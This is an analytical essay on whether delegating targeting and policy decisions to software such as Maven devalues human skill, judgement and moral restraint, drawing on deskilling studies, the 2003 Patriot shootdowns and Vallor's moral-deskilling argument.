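# Does delegating decisions to machines devalue human skill, judgement and empathy in war and policy?

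## What is handed to machines, and four ways a human ability can lose value

Armed forces and government offices increasingly give machines parts of decisions that people used to make on their own, such as which building to bomb, which benefit claim to investigate, and which report an analyst should read first. Critics argue that this weakens the abilities such decisions need, above all empathy and patient analysis, and that institutions don't notice the loss because of their faith in technical solutions. Defenders reply that software takes over routine tasks and leaves people more time for work that requires a person.

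Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, worry that as software does more of the sorting, military officers will go from deciding to supervising, with less time to reflect. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, hopes that people could spend more of their time on strategic choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war, while machines handle the technical detail. But Kahn qualifies this hope with the words "in a perfect world" and also warns about people who trust a machine over the evidence in front of them. Both essays are arguments without data of their own, and in both, the danger lies mainly in how people work with the machine.

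To answer this question, we need to know what people hand to machines and what they then lose. Delegation here means giving a machine part or all of a decision, from gathering facts to choosing and acting.

### A targeting cell and its software

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the six-step process American officers use to choose targets for air strikes. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the result into a war plan, and the operations staff issue orders to the units that will fly.

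The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, speeds up several of these steps. It puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. The command that runs US operations in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An officer selects a target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result in the same interface.

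Accounts differ on how much the language model inside Maven contributes. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that makes no targeting recommendations itself. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who says such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. If the second account is right, the software already helps with work that people would once have called understanding the enemy.

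Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. Pentagon officials say it has more than 100,000 users and credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### Degrees of delegation

Maven is mostly a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends options while a person formally decides. But a cell can hand over much less or much more to machines than Maven allows.

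At the lowest level of delegation, the machine only displays information. Before Maven, analysts might consult several disconnected systems and carry printouts between them. With a shared map, they can find everything in one place and still pick out the targets themselves. If the software also ranks options, it begins to influence the choice, because somebody had to decide in advance what makes one option better than another. For example, the aircraft that can arrive sooner may carry a larger bomb, so the ranking depends on how much weight each factor was given.

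Further up, the machine recommends complete actions and a person must approve each one, which is called having a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven worked this way in Iran, where it identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans of attack. The person's role can become very small. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier used a phone or tablet to approve a target and pass it on. A Palantir representative described another case in which the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile.

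A human is "on the loop" when a machine acts while a person supervises and can intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of the Phalanx gun, which has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it, but when more missiles arrive than a person can track, the sailor switches it to automatic and it engages them faster than any human could.

Beyond that, the machine acts alone. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, used where the enemy has cut communications. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which then finds its own target and cannot be recalled. Horowitz still counts this as human judgement, exercised before launch. A critic could accept that description but object that the judgement comes too early.

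A single scale is too simple to describe a real cell, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. Maven automates much of the gathering, a fair amount of the analysis and less of the choosing. Two people can therefore both describe the same cell correctly and disagree about whether its officers "still decide".

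The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) does not mandate human involvement in every operational engagement, although Annett and Giordano write that it does. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets out a review process for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, which would make little sense if the directive banned them. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, confirms that it contains no human-in-the-loop rule and that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. The directive also exempts systems that are not weapons, so planning software like Maven probably falls outside it.

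The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present.

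### When a person still signs

Even if an officer in the cell must approve every strike, the software can still affect what the officer approves. Annett and Giordano point to narrowing, ranking and framing. If the detection model boxes forty vehicles out of four thousand, the officer weighs those forty and never looks at the rest. A hurried officer who starts at the top of the ranked list may never reach the bottom. An officer who compares options by time, distance and fuel will find it easy to weigh those factors, but the comparison leaves out how the enemy leadership will read the strike, so the officer must remember to ask.

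E-International Relations (2022) generalises the point by treating a decision as the output of a process. US Army planners, for example, list in advance the decisions a commander will probably have to make, and link each one to events on the ground and to prepared responses. If software is then used to assess whether those events have occurred, it influences the choice before the commander makes it.

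The Minab school strike shows how early an error can enter the targeting process. During the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the city. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had belonged to the neighboring military base until a fence separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. The outdated entry came from a human agency's records, and a slower staff using them could also have missed the error, even if Defense One is right to infer that targeting had become too fast for people to check.

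Pace still matters, as a rough calculation shows. Tom's Hardware reports that the head of the agency then managing Maven's imagery work put the system's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Twenty reviewers sharing these would have 72 seconds for each. The pace in Iran was far slower, with 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 14 an hour around the clock. At that rate, the same twenty people would have more than an hour per target. On the first day, with over 1,000 targets, they would have had less than half an hour. These averages exclude recommendations that officers reviewed and rejected, so the actual time for each recommendation would be shorter.

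In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that rely on AI. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* points out that approval can become a formality when an officer lacks the time or the independent information to review the system's recommendation.

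Human staffs have always influenced their commanders in the same way, by leaving things off the list and putting their favourites first, so influence over a decision cannot by itself count as a harm. The difference may lie in how well the commander can push back. A commander can ask an analyst why a building is on the list and notice the hesitation in the answer. Whether the commander can question software as effectively depends on its design and on whether the commander knows enough to ask.

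### Four senses of "devalue"

The abilities in dispute are skill, judgement and empathy. Skill is the practised ability to do a task well, such as telling a missile launcher from a lorry in poor footage. Judgement is deciding which outcomes matter, how much they matter, and what to do given a prediction. Empathy means both understanding an adversary's fears and how it sees its interests, and feeling concern for the people a strike will harm.

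Any of these can lose value in four ways:

1. Loss of the ability itself: it decays, or newcomers never learn it.
2. Loss of occasions: people still have the ability, but their work no longer calls for it.
3. Loss of standing: the institution gives it fewer posts, less money or less respect.
4. Loss of recognised worth: people deny that the ability matters, because a machine gets equal results.

One loss may well cause another. For example, an officer who never reads raw imagery will probably get worse at it. But each loss can also happen alone, so the claim that one caused another needs its own evidence.

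Suppose a staff college drops its course on reading raw imagery to make room for Maven. Its graduates join a cell that has kept all its posts, under a commander who prizes imagery readers, on a network that enemy jamming brings down every few weeks. The graduates would have occasions to use the skill and would be respected for it, but they cannot do the work. The US Army is building Maven into officer education, and U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* quotes a staff-college official who wants graduates to integrate seamlessly with the units they join. This shows what officers will learn, but not yet what the new material will displace. A direct test would be to switch off the software and compare officers who trained with it to those who trained without it.

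An ability can lose one occasion for its use and keep the rest of its value. Kahn notes that the Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Nobody thinks less of the pilots for it, and they fly the aircraft by hand at other times. A veteran weaponeer would be in a similar position if Maven matched munitions to targets and the weaponeer stayed in practice through exercises. System logs could supply evidence by recording how often officers nominate a target themselves, alter a recommendation or turn one down. A high approval rate would not prove much by itself, since good recommendations deserve approval.

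Standing can fall even when no machine has taken over the work. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its guidelines for responsible AI received authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Officials on AI projects told them that more access to such expertise would help, so it was still needed. This evidence concerns the standing of only one kind of expert, and it does not show that delegation caused the vacancies. Assessing the standing of people in the targeting cell would require budgets, promotion records and headcounts. Headcounts can mislead, because if twenty people with Maven do what two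 thousand once did, as CSIS reports of one exercise series, each of the twenty may matter more than before.

Loss of recognised worth depends on what people believe. The cell could keep its officers, train them without the software, give them real targets to choose and promote them on schedule, and its commander could still conclude that their understanding of the enemy, and of the families living near the target, was only ever a means to accurate strikes, which Maven now delivers equally well. The claim that the results are equal can be checked once a measure is chosen. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it offers measure speed and staff numbers, not judgement. The claim that understanding was only ever a means is an ethical one. Someone may hold that a person who orders a killing ought to grasp what the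 order means, even if a machine would have picked the same target. Surveys could show how many officers agree with that view, but not whether it is right.

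## Skill: what happens when people stop practising

Of the four ways an ability can lose value, loss of the ability itself is the easiest to test, because you can take the machine away and see how people do without it. This loss is usually called deskilling, which means that a person or a profession loses skill because a machine or procedure now does the work. Harry Braverman's 1974 book on factory and office work made the idea famous. You On AI Field Guide's *Deskilling in the AI Age* summarises his argument that managers broke craft work into routine operations and moved the workers' knowledge into the system, so they could use less skilled, cheaper labour. Braverman was concerned about power as well as ability. A machinist whose lathe now runs from a program may have lost only bargaining power and still know how to cut metal by hand.

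The word covers three changes that need different evidence. An imagery analyst who used to find missile launchers in raw footage may get worse at it after years of checking boxes that software has drawn. That is decay, and to show it, someone must have tested the analyst earlier. A recruit who arrives after the software may never learn to read raw footage at all, which only a comparison with recruits who trained without it can reveal. Or the analyst may swap the old skill for a new one, such as knowing in which terrain the detection model tends to fail. A swap does harm if people still need the old skill, or if nobody teaches the new one. (Shannon Vallor's "moral deskilling" extends the idea to the ability to see and do what is right, which raises problems of its own.)

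### The machine takes the easy cases

The classic argument that automation undermines the people who supervise it comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. It runs as follows:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator keeps the tasks that they could not work out how to hand over, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.
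2. Skills weaken without use. Hands lose their timing, and people are slower to recall knowledge that they rarely need.
3. An operator who only watches also has a poorer picture of what the process is doing right now. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture.
4. The machine hands over control when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment.
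5. The person therefore gets the hardest cases with the least practice.

Bainbridge also points out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, and that the plant depended on skills their successors would have no chance to acquire. Operators get less practice the better the machine works, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

This argument about the operator is hard to fault if skills weaken as the second step claims. It does not follow that the plant as a whole becomes less safe, because the machine may prevent more accidents than the operator fails to stop through lack of practice.

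### Skills that fade

Aviation has the longest record of what happens to skills when people stop practising. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become worse at recalling procedures and doing mental calculations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens to pilots who fly regularly but let computers do most of the work.

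In one study, 16 working airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. They flew fairly well by hand, although only two of them ever practised with all the aids off. During arrivals, the pilots missed 7 of 48 speed assignments with the autopilot and its guidance off, and 4 of 48 with everything on, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along the route. None of the pilots had kept in practice without it, and only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

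In another test the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors and switched off the warning system that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but 15 still followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

Casner and colleagues attribute these errors to disuse, but they tested each pilot only once. They had no scores from before the pilots moved to automated aircraft and no comparison group that still navigated the old way, so some of the errors may be unrelated to automation. The best evidence for decay is that Casner's pilots had the same strengths and weaknesses as the pilots of 1971. Within Casner's group, pilots whose minds wandered more during the sessions also made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that people keep a skill by following along as the computer works, but inattentive pilots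 may just make more mistakes.

The study is now twelve years old, and its encouraging result about hand flying comes from pilots who had learned with little automation. They had spent an average of roughly 4,800 hours in aircraft with no flight management computer. Casner and colleagues warn that the result may not hold if airlines train new pilots differently.

In medicine, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible polyps on the video during the examination. Because of a trial, the software ran on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least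 one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, working without the software, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But in the same months, Poland also suspended its screening programme, the clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection fell most at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, which could be regression to the mean. Doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions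 against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

Something seems to have lowered detection even when doctors used the software, which makes the decline harder to explain as lost skill. With the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had it, although earlier trials suggest that such software adds about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues think the cause was deskilling, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could produce the same numbers.

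These doctors also never stopped practising. They did nearly half of their examinations in the later period without AI, so it would be strange if they had lost 28 years of skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. If that is right, the doctors were looking less carefully, and they might recover much faster than people who have to relearn a skill.

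A longer Japanese study points to the opposite conclusion, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a comment in the journal *Endoscopy*. Over three years, endoscopists who worked with such software kept getting better at detecting adenomas, even when it was off. In the same data, however, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without the software. The comment suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the adenoma count, which both studies rely on, is a poor measure of skill.

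### Skills that never form

The pilots and the endoscopists had all learned the job before they started using the machines. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people who were learning something new. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

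Programmers who used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin call it 17%. Anthropic, the AI company where the work took place, gives averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without. The company sells AI coding tools, so the result goes against its commercial interest. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could be chance. Everyone who had it finished both programs, but four of the 26 people without it did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors, against one for those with it, and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

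How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the score of those without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more with any tool.

The session took about an hour, the quiz came straight after the task, and nobody needed Trio for their job. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is far less capable than the agents programmers use in late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less when tools do more of the work.

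Newer studies support the same conclusion. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once they lost it, and people asked more often when they had to give up less to get it. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and matched them to the entry lists of supervised contests that ban it. Yao argues that two programmers can submit equally good AI-assisted work when only one has learned anything. The records suggest that supervised qualifying rounds can reveal which one has.

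None of this proves that a whole profession is losing its skills. That is hard to show because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains, experiments measure learning in small groups, while usage data cover huge numbers of people without measuring what they learn. Maven's figure of 100,000 users, for example, doesn't measure what those users learn.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

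The best-documented military case is Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. Patriot cannot fire in its semi-automatic mode until a person authorises the shot, but in its automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an older system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and identification mistakes are more likely.

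When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which come in too fast for people to handle each step of the interception. The Army emerged from the war confident in it. In the following years, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and shortened their training.

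During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a radar-seeking missile. Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired. With no ballistic missile in the sky, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it. Hawley counts 11 missile engagements in that war, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

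Very little of this is skill decay. The crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and an Army board of inquiry criticised that training for its "rote drills". They lacked the newer skill of knowing how the machine classifies a track, when to doubt it, and what each setting will make it do. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Automation had made this knowledge necessary, and the Army had cut the training that could have provided it. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

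Two shootdowns cannot show how much better a well-trained crew would have done. Hawley also blames the system's design, which gave crews few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it. He is also defending a position he first set out in an unpublished 1992 paper, though he deserves some credit for predicting the problem eleven years before it happened. Later tests give stronger support to his view of training. The Army had added scenarios based on the shootdowns without making its courses much longer, and crews still had similar incidents, especially when events did not go as expected.

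### What decay costs

Some invented numbers help to show how worrying this loss of skill is. Suppose that a machine gets 100 of every 10,000 decisions wrong, and that a person in good practice catches and corrects 95 of those errors, leaving 5. After years of watching the machine, the person catches only 70, leaving 30. People working alone, in full practice, would get 500 of the 10,000 decisions wrong.

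Critics can point out that failures have risen sixfold, from 5 to 30 in every 10,000 decisions, and that lost skill explains all of the increase. Defenders can answer that people deciding alone would fail 500 times. Even if the person checking the machine caught no errors, there would be only 100 failures, so on these numbers lost skill could not justify going back to people alone. It could justify paying for practice, which might prevent the 25 additional failures.

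The defenders' answer depends on the machine's error rate staying low. If *m* is the share of decisions that the machine gets wrong and *r* is the share of those errors that the person corrects, the pair fails at the rate *m* × (1 − *r*). With *r* at 70%, the pair does worse than practised people alone, who fail 5% of the time, once *m* passes about 17%. An airline may never see such a rate, but an enemy with jammers and decoys will try to produce one. At a machine error rate of 20%, a practised crew would bring overall failures down to 1%, while a rusty crew would leave them at 6%. If the machine stops working entirely, the rusty crew has to work alone, and the 5% rate no longer applies because it assumes people who are in practice.

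The example also counts every failure as equally bad. If the machine's 30 remaining errors are on average more than about 17 times as harmful as the 500 made by people alone, they do more harm in total. One bad entry in a target database or one wrong mode setting can be that harmful.

### Skills worth letting go

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) offers a reason not to try to preserve every skill. In passages from *The Age of De-Skilling*, reproduced in a blog post of the same name by Bownds (2025), he argues that human capability lies partly in networks of people who supply what others lack. Nobody alone knows how to make a pencil, for example, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. On this view, the armed forces may lose nothing when an officer can no longer match bombs to buildings from memory, even though the officer has lost a skill.

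That holds as long as somebody in the network still has the skill and others can reach them in time. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, so one part of the network made up for the weakness of another. This may work well enough against aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission.

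Another approach is to sort skills by importance. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that people should avoid deskilling only in "fundamental skills". It accepts relying on a pocket calculator but objects to having a language model write one's first academic essay. Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, an essay by a former US deputy assistant secretary of defense, argues that officials should keep their critical thinking skills and work out which other skills they can safely give up. Its evidence comes from studies of AI and critical thinking in office work, and from the Polish colonoscopies, which are very different from policy analysis.

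A more practical test is whether anyone needs the skill to notice that the machine has failed, or to carry on without it. People might not need to calculate fuel by hand if a second, independent program can check the first, but they do need to recognise a school in a satellite picture, because the database may be wrong.

### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was not possible. At one automated plant, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

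Regular practice is a popular remedy, but the evidence that it works is thinner than its popularity suggests. American flying rules reflect the assumption that mental skills need more frequent use. A pilot may go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight with no passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. Yet in Casner and colleagues' simulator, pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than those who did not. They may have rehearsed the same few faults every time. Hawley wants crews to train on hard and varied cases for this reason, but admits that extreme situations are difficult to simulate. Bainbridge had already recommended teaching general strategies, because people cannot practise for faults that nobody has foreseen.

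The Polish doctors' results cast some doubt on this remedy. If the software did cause their decline, working without it about half the time did not prevent the decline. But to test the remedy, researchers would have to assign people at random to practise by hand or not, and nobody did that in any of these studies.

Practising on real cases also causes failures. In the invented example, each decision that a person takes alone has a 5% chance of going wrong. If some manual work keeps the person's rescue rate at 95%, the practice causes more failures than it prevents once people take more than about 5% of decisions by hand. Simulators avoid these failures, and so does following the machine's work closely enough to predict its next step. Casner and colleagues also propose this second method, but they doubt that people can keep their minds on a system that hardly ever fails.

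### From cockpits and clinics to command

How far these findings apply to a targeting cell depends on the job. Endoscopy is close to imagery analysis because in both, people search video for small things while software marks some of them. An army could repeat the Polish study on its own analysts, using footage whose contents it already knows. The programming trial is relevant to officers who are introduced to Maven at staff college before they have planned many strikes without it. They may learn to plan by using the software, as the programmers who asked about concepts seem to have learned Trio, or they may learn only how to get a plan out of it.

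The effect on commanders is harder to predict. Pilots' mental skills faded more than their manual ones, and a commander's skills are almost all mental, which suggests that command is more at risk than flying. But the pilots struggled with procedures, such as checking the chart and setting the next course. A commander has no set procedure for deciding whether one more strike will end a war or widen it, so the evidence from pilots may not apply to that kind of judgement.

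Pilots also get faster and clearer feedback than generals. A pilot finds out within minutes whether an approach was good, while a general may direct one major war in a career and never learn whether another choice would have turned out better. If this kind of knowledge grows only through use and feedback, as Bainbridge holds, then generals never got much of it from the job, even before software. They got it from exercises, history and time spent under other commanders, and an army can keep Maven out of some of that. But it would have trouble telling whether doing so had worked, because generals have no measure of skill comparable to the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy.

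## Moral skill: whether soldiers can learn restraint without exercising it

Pilots who let a computer navigate may lose the ability to do it themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that soldiers could similarly lose restraint, because they learn it by making decisions that machines are starting to take over. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) calls this moral deskilling, an idea she developed in a second paper in 2015. If she is right, delegation could make soldiers worse at judging when to use force, even while it makes their weapons more accurate.

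### Practical wisdom

Vallor's argument builds on Aristotle, who held that people acquire a virtue much as they acquire a craft, through repeated practice. Someone learning to be honest starts by copying an honest person, and only later sees why honesty is good. By then they also know whom to tell the truth to, when, how, and how much of it. Aristotle called this ability to judge what a situation calls for *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff school, contrast it with technical skill, which follows fixed rules. They think commanders need practical wisdom because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter morally in a battle.

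Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, retells a case from Afghanistan. In 2004 Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was with a sniper team near the Pakistani border when a girl of five or six came towards them with a couple of goats. She was spotting for Taliban fighters, so under the laws of war she was a combatant and the team could shoot her. Scharre recalls that nobody raised the possibility of shooting her when they discussed the failed mission afterwards. A rule against shooting children would also have protected her, but somebody has to see that such a rule is needed and recognise cases that the rules don't cover.

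### Vallor's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Soldiers need virtues such as courage, honour and compassion to use force with restraint, and these virtues require moral skill. Wanting to do right is not enough if a soldier cannot tell what matters in a situation or what to do about it.
2. People acquire moral skill only by practising in real situations, with good examples to follow and correction when they go wrong.
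3. Automation removes this practice when machines decide whom to attack, when, and with how much force.
4. Supervising the machine does not replace the practice. A supervisor may have a fraction of a second for each decision and dozens or hundreds of robots to watch, and so may have less discretion than an air traffic controller.
5. Moral skill has worth beyond the outcomes it secures, so its loss would matter even if machines got equal or better results.

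Vallor concludes that automation could leave the military profession without the moral skill it depends on, unless armed forces take steps to prevent this.

She presents this as a risk, and accepts that whether a technology deskills anyone is an empirical question that depends on how people use it. Armies can cause the same loss without machines, she accepts, by giving officers legalistic templates and decision trees to follow. She thinks machines could also improve moral skill, for example through software that points out morally important features of a battlefield or shows soldiers how well their past decisions fit the norms of honour and restraint. She favours automating only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and leaving soldiers plenty of decisions elsewhere.

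### Robots that behave better than soldiers

Vallor tests the last step by supposing that the roboticist Ronald Arkin is right that robots could one day apply force more ethically than people. In her thought experiment, the robots feel no anger, fear or desire for revenge, they make fewer mistakes than the best-trained soldiers, and soldiers no longer decide when to kill. Vallor thinks something important would still be missing. Even if machines made all our beautiful and useful objects, she thinks it would be sad if no human being could make them any more, and that losing moral skill would be far worse.

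The comparison leaves out that a soldier's mistakes in practising restraint can kill people, whereas a carpenter's mistakes waste wood. Suppose, for illustration, that robots wrongly kill someone in 2 of every 100 attacks and soldiers in 5. An army that reserves 1,000 attacks for its soldiers to practise on would then accept 30 more attacks that wrongly kill someone. It would be very hard to justify this to the victims' families by pointing to the soldiers' character. Vallor agrees that lower civilian casualties must count in any moral assessment. But her policy of automating only where people are gravely inadequate doesn't settle this case, since the robots do better everywhere.

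She also answers that military virtue has benefits beyond the results of a single attack. It can lead enemies to see each other as professionals and hold back a little. It gives soldiers a moral context for brutal acts and helps the public welcome them home. She says that where armies abandoned it, as in Rwanda and at Srebrenica, distrust and resentment can last for generations.

These are also outcomes, though, so they don't show that moral skill has value beyond its outcomes. They might outweigh the 30 attacks, but Vallor gives no way to estimate them. A war in which robots rarely killed civilians might even leave less resentment. Someone who still thinks the loss matters has to value human moral ability for itself, as many people do, and then say how many lives it is worth.

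### A supervisor with nothing to draw on

Vallor's other thought experiment concerns software that defends government networks and can launch counterattacks. She assumes that it always selects a just and proportionate response. A policy requires a person to approve or reject each counterattack, but people no longer make such decisions themselves, so it is unclear where the supervisor would have learned to judge them. Vallor argues that people deserve the authority to overrule a decision only if they have expertise in making similar decisions. They get that expertise from practice, their mistakes, and others who already have it.

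A supervisor's ignorance does harm only if the software makes mistakes, and real software does. This makes the argument about supervisors better than the one about robots, because it doesn't depend on moral skill having worth for its own sake. As in Bainbridge's automated plants, any weakness would appear mainly in the first supervisors' successors.

Vallor may be too strict in saying that a supervisor must have made similar decisions. A hospital ethics committee can judge whether an operation was right even if none of its members could perform it. A supervisor might also review far more cases than any soldier sees in a career, and could learn from them if someone reported back on what each attack had done. This would still be practice, though narrower than making the decisions unaided. Reviewing cases would also take time, and the weapons that worry Vallor most leave a supervisor almost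 none, though the officers who approved targets in Iran probably had much more.

Vallor's argument also applies beyond fast weapons. She discusses an algorithm, developed at West Point, that ranks members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to put mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. If officers came to rely on this software to choose targets, and on similar software to choose between killing and capture, they might do little more than pass its decisions down the chain of command. Ringquist and Thompson extend the worry to all decision-support systems. They argue that deferring to a machine is also a habit, and that officers who do it routinely may weaken their practical wisdom even when the advice is good.

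### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

Hovd disputes the claim that soldiers can learn restraint only by practising it in war. Hovd quotes a 2015 paper in which Vallor says that soldiers cannot acquire military virtues in a classroom or even a simulator, but only "in the actual practical context of war". Hovd thinks this treats military virtue as having nothing in common with ordinary courage or compassion, and raises two objections.

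One objection is that most modern soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it, so their restraint must build on something they already had. The other is that if people can judge the conduct of war only after practising it, members of the US Congress are no better placed to exercise civilian control over the military than Vallor's supervisor is to oversee the robots.

Hovd's main example is one that Vallor herself admires. In the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in two hamlets of the Vietnamese village of Son My. Hugh Thompson, a warrant officer, was supporting the operation with his observation helicopter crew. When he realised what was happening, he landed between fleeing villagers and the advancing troops.

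Hovd points to Thompson's life before the army, as described in a biography by Trent Angers. Thompson's family valued discipline and integrity and condemned the racism around them in Georgia. He had been a Boy Scout and active in the Episcopal Church. Hovd suggests that a person with this background could also supervise autonomous weapons responsibly.

We can't tell from one man's life where his courage came from. Many of the soldiers who did the killing had presumably also gone to church and learned right from wrong at home. But their conduct is a problem for Vallor too, because being at war did not teach them restraint. She could reply that practice teaches restraint only with good examples and correction, which these men evidently lacked. That is plausible, but an army can also provide both away from combat.

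The objection about Congress is weaker. A committee that investigates a campaign can take months and call witnesses, while an officer has to notice what is wrong with a particular strike before it happens. Civilians could be good at investigating campaigns but bad at spotting problems with a strike in time.

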